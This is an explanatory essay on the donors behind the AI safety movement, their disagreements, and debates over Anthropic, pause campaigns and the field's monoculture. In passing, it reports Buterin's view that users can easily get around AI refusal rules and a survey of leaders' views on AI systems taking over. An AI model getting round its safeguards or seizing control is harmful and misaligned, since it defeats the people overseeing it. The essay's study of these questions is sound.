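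Critics can also fairly say that Anthropic has changed its position. Clark opposed licensing in 2023, when the company was two years old. Now that it is one of the most valuable companies in the world, Anthropic supports giving the government power to block a training run, which comes close to licensing. But AI systems have also become far more dangerous since 2023, and Trump's own officials moved toward testing models before release for that reason.

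The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It would delay whichever company had the strongest model, and rivals further behind could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. Anthropic would gain only if it expected to be among those catching up, or if the testing rules slowed its rivals more than the wait slowed Anthropic.

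## How united are the donors and the people they fund?

By late 2026 the donors did not all want the same rules, though critics who accuse them of planning to profit together from regulation assume that they do. Thiel was calling AI safety advocates soldiers of the Antichrist. Musk was running an AI company and fighting his former partners at OpenAI in court. Buterin had publicly rejected the political work of the Future of Life Institute, which his gift had made rich. The people the donors fund also disagree, mainly about whether anyone should be building advanced AI.

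### Thiel, Musk and Buterin

In September 2025 Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, comes to power before Christ returns. He said that today the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reported the remarks, drawing on recordings that the Washington Post obtained. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reported that in the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

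*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that explains Thiel's views without endorsing them, summarizes the reasoning behind the insult. In this account, the Antichrist promises peace and safety but creates a stagnant world state, and AI is the only promising way out of stagnation. People who want a global treaty to stop AI are therefore helping the Antichrist, whether they know it or not. Thiel has also said that the Antichrist would probably present "as an effective altruist".

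Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026 and published a second essay on the theme that summer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, accepts that the theology may be sincere but points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate his businesses. So the lead early donor to Yudkowsky's institute now has financial interests and convictions that put him at odds with AI safety advocates. A critic could fairly answer that Thiel stopped being an important donor to AI safety a decade before the lectures.

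Musk was a reluctant ally of other rich men from the start. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it, according to *Musk’s Failed OpenAI Lawsuit Underscores xAI’s Struggles* (Ostrovsky, 2026). He founded his own company, xAI, in 2023 after a dispute over who would control OpenAI. He then sued to reverse OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business and return roughly $150 billion to its nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late.

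In a separate case, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolize the chatbot market. Apple has settled, and a Texas jury will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Musk's donations haven't won his company, xAI, much favor from AI safety groups either. His foundation has been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's latest *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, rated nine AI companies. A panel of seven outside experts gave xAI an F, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at the company. An organization that took orders from Musk would be unlikely to publish these findings.

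Musk's relations with Anthropic changed for commercial reasons. He had called the company "woke" and "evil", but in May 2026 it agreed to take over all the computing capacity at one of xAI's data centers. He then wrote that nobody he had met at Anthropic "set off my evil detector".

Buterin's break with the Future of Life Institute is the most useful case because it directly concerns AI policy. In March 2026 he wrote that his 2021 donation did not mean he agreed with the institute's current approach. He explained that he had donated because he liked a plan that covered AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, along with work on peace and on helping people reason well. The institute had since turned to cultural and political campaigning.

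CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin objects to FLI's approach because he thinks big, well-funded political campaigns can provoke a backlash and lead to solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", such as governments banning AI models that anyone can download or putting one approved company in charge. He also thinks people can easily get around rules that make AI models refuse dangerous requests. He would rather fund technology that helps people defend themselves, and has recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and systems.

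According to Buterin, the institute replies that circumstances have changed since 2021. Artificial general intelligence is much closer, it says, and somebody has to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets. Both positions are reasonable, and they lead to very different spending. When David Sacks called Buterin's gift a "war chest" for doomers, Buterin no longer wanted the money used that way. Donors can't easily direct money they have already given away, which weakens the claim that the billionaires control the campaigns. It also means that the institute can spend a fortune on politics without answering to Buterin.

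### Do Tallinn and Moskovitz want the same things?

Agreement between Tallinn and Moskovitz matters more, because they still pay for much of the field. Tallinn gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund a list of priorities, many of which are restrictions on AI. Besides the speed limits and off-switches, Manifund lists data center certification and labeling requirements among them. Tallinn also wants to support safety controls built into hardware, and AI tools for health care and for improving human intelligence.

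Coefficient Giving, which spends most of Moskovitz's money, has a wider program that covers technical research, security, training and policy work, and it also buys shares in safety companies. In September 2026 it invited founders to propose new organizations and offered them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient's staff usually find recipients themselves, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time advisers in 2026, two of them anonymous.

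But the two men's money increasingly goes through the same channels. The fund's main 2026 round was its first with more than one donor, and Moskovitz paid for nearly half of it. Both men also support Lightcone Commons, to which Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other donors matched it. This is coordination in the ordinary sense, and any count of independent sources of money should reflect it.

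The donors' pooled money was not distributed as the fund's organizers had expected. The organizers planned for $2 million to $4 million to go through a track called "Freedom", but it received $31.2 million, about half the round. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that manages the process, said the result had caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and that his company had not handled some of the applications those evaluators had recommended.

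The evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, who both want to stop the race to superintelligence. Two of Anthropic's first investors are therefore taking advice on their giving from people who oppose the company's work.

### Should anyone be building it?

The oldest serious split among people who worry about AI is between those who build advanced models to make them safe and those who want everyone to stop. Anthropic's founders belong to the first group. They argue, roughly, that somebody will build such systems anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence rivals and governments.

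Critics within the movement reply that a "safety-first" company still has to compete. They argue that by making better models, Anthropic pushed its rivals to move faster, and that its safety research could never make up for the lost time. One critic told Tallinn in an online discussion that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without him and Moskovitz, and that it would have been better to agree not to help launch another such company. The critic admitted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and given up any influence over them.

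Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on how much it sped up the race and how much its research has reduced the danger, and nobody has a good measure of either. The Future of Life Institute's ratings offer some support to both Anthropic's supporters and its critics. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, but that grade was a C+, and it got a D+ on existential safety.

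The argument became more heated in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The company said the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, called this an excuse in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objected that Anthropic was taking back its promise not to release potentially unsafe models, and that the new policy committed it to safety only while it was in the lead. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute.

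The two sides' stated positions are closer than they sound. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that stops all the companies at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they support having the option to slow down or pause, provided leading companies in several countries, including China, do so together and can check on one another. The two sides disagree about what to do until then. Yudkowsky's side thinks no company should be racing, and Anthropic thinks it has to keep up.

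Some Anthropic staff side with the critics. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

### Did the big funders avoid the people who want a pause?

Campaigners for a pause have long complained, with some evidence, that the largest funders keep away from them. Open Philanthropy made its big grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, when MIRI was doing mathematical research. MIRI turned to communications and policy only in 2024, so those grants don't show that Open Philanthropy would fund a campaign to stop AI.

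In a February 2026 survey, the field's leaders said which risks and kinds of work deserved more resources, but a pause was not one of the categories. One respondent objected that a slowdown or moratorium should have its own category and get "much more".

Tallinn is a partial exception, since off-switches and speed limits come close to what the campaigners want. But the company that manages his fund's grants will not work with people who spread messages advocating violence, a rule few donors would object to. It also does not want to recommend grants for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen the public debate. Managers could apply that second rule to a lot of ordinary protest, depending on how they read it.

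Moskovitz's decision to join both of Tallinn's preferred funding channels may change how united the donors are. By November 1, Lightcone Commons had not published a list of the groups it would fund, so outsiders could not tell how much of his money had reached the campaigners.

### The statement against Anthropic

The disagreement became very public on November 18, 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees.

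Several signers depend on donors who helped launch Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving co-founded Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn. If the donors funded these groups to protect their shares, the funding served that purpose very poorly.

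Grantees had little reason to fear that Moskovitz would punish them for this, because he had already given away his stake in Anthropic and himself wanted the company to slow down.

None of the statement's signers, about 90 in all, works for METR, Redwood Research, RAND or Coefficient Giving. These organizations study AI systems alongside the companies or advise governments, and some need the companies' cooperation. Their staff may disagree with the statement or may have judged it unwise to sign. Either way, the people who campaign in public and the people who work with the companies seem to have split over it.

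Many of the signers come from outside AI safety. They include Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Émile P. Torres, whom Tiku interviewed in 2022 as a critic of effective altruism. Other signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, and Tim Estes, the chairman of Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage describes as a pro-AI group that spent money on Republican Senate candidates. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

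The statement's wording helped the signatories agree, because it was vague enough for both opponents and supporters of regulation to sign. It accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which is close to David Sacks's complaint and would suit someone who thinks there are too many rules. The organizer's own announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), instead accuses Anthropic of having lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

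Some signers also had commercial reasons to sign. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. The statement is strong evidence that donors' money does not stop recipients from speaking out about Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that the signers agree on what should happen next.

### What the leaders believe

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs a private meeting for leaders in the field, the Summit on Existential Security. Before the 2026 meeting, its organizers asked attendees about AI and other risks, and 59 agreed to have their answers published.

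| Question | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25 percent | 14 to 50 percent | 5 to 95 percent |
| Year by which there is a 50 percent chance of AI that can do more than 90 percent of jobs | 2033 | 2031 to 2036 | 2027 to 2045 |

Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent will want very different policies. The respondents also disagreed about what the danger is. A few thought extinction was unlikely and worried mainly about people losing control of their future.

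Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger of a small group of people using AI to seize power, for instance to create a permanent dictatorship. On the danger of AI systems themselves taking over, the field's founding worry, the average answer leaned slightly toward spending less, which doesn't fit the picture of people obsessed with rogue machines. Respondents who expected very capable AI by 2032 tended to want more work on AI takeover, and those who expected it later tended to want less. Only 15 percent put technical safety research among the three kinds of work that most needed a lot more money.

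Compared with outsiders, though, the group looks much more uniform. Nobody in it put the risk below 5 percent. In an earlier forecasting tournament that included subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 percent, excluding the most extreme answers. The tournament's question was narrower because it left out disempowerment, but the difference is far too large for that to be the only reason.

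The summit's forecasts of when AI will arrive are also much closer together than those in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked when all work would be automated, and the middle half of the answers ran from roughly 2045 to after 2120. AI has advanced very fast since then, so many of those researchers would surely give earlier dates now, and the summit's question set a lower bar. Even so, the summit's spread of five years, against more than 75 in the survey, suggests that the people at the summit had been reading and talking to one another.

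Some members of the movement made this objection when the organizers published the results. One estimated that the invitees represented about 30 percent of thinking about AI safety, and complained that the organizers had asked attendees to read essays on human takeovers and then polled them on the same subject. An organizer replied that many people had probably answered before reading anything, and that disagreements over priorities were part of the reason for the survey.

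Another critic divided the field into several groups that think differently, including MIRI, the pause campaigners, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. The survey is therefore best read as describing the circle closest to the main funders, which the critics accuse of thinking alike.

### The charge of monoculture

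In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff, who quote the phrase, think the criticism is partly right. They trace the problem to a culture that grew up around MIRI and the website Less Wrong, where many members read the same essays by Yudkowsky. People in this culture liked to settle questions with numbers, valued being open to unpleasant conclusions, and mostly welcomed the idea that technology would transform human beings. Effective altruism later joined it. Campos founded SaferAI, which Tallinn funds, so this is an insider's account.

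Few people at the early institutes had a background in technical AI research, but the institutes produced most of the influential early articles. Researchers and officials still use the institutes' vocabulary, including "alignment". Campos and Schiff compare the field to the community of nuclear safety experts, an elite-led effort rather than a mass movement.

Money and training strengthen the culture. BlueDot Impact, which Coefficient funds, trains newcomers and gives grants to people who want to change careers. In September 2026, BlueDot took over Coefficient's career grants. It also funds small new projects and can introduce their founders to Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. Someone could learn about AI safety, leave a job and start an organization without asking anyone outside this circle for money.

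Some people and organizations also have more than one role in the funding. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its AI safety program. In 2026 the managers of Tallinn's fund asked nine organizations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. The four whose names are public include the Center for AI Safety, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, and FAR.AI, which itself gets money from the fund. The panel's advice is not binding, and the Foundation for American Innovation is hardly one of the field's established groups. Still, an applicant who had offended those groups might reasonably worry about the panel's advice.

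People who share teachers, websites and funders can disagree fiercely over whether Anthropic should exist and still agree, without anyone instructing them, that AI could destroy humanity, that this is among the most important problems in the world, and that estimating probabilities is a good way to think about it. Someone who doubts all three is unlikely to apply for a grant. Earlier research found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics rarely write papers together, which points the same way.

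The monoculture charge was probably truer of the early field than it is now. A history compiled in 2026 sorts 323 events, such as papers, grants and the founding of organizations, by subject. Philosophy, forecasting and the mathematical theory of ideal AI agents made up 67 percent of the events from 2005 to 2013, but only 6 percent from 2024 to mid-2026. By that last period, technical work on real systems had grown to about 60 percent, and governments and companies were each behind about a quarter of the events. The 67 percent figure rests on nine events, so the exact number means little, but other accounts agree on the direction of the change.

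Publications have also spread well beyond the original circle. According to the same history, papers about training AI on human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Most of the researchers were probably just using a standard technique. Papers on reading the inner workings of AI models rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. These counts come from keyword searches and don't record who employed or paid the researchers, so they can't show what share of AI safety research still depends on the donors.

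### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best evidence that people can reach these worries without the donors. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had spent his career at universities and at Google, and did not need a grant from Moskovitz or Tallinn. LeCun, however, has dismissed the fear of extinction.

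Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's Montreal institute $2.4 million for AI safety research in 2017, but by his own account he began to take the loss of human control seriously only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The grant apparently did less to persuade him than a few months of using the chatbot. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, with early backing from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy.
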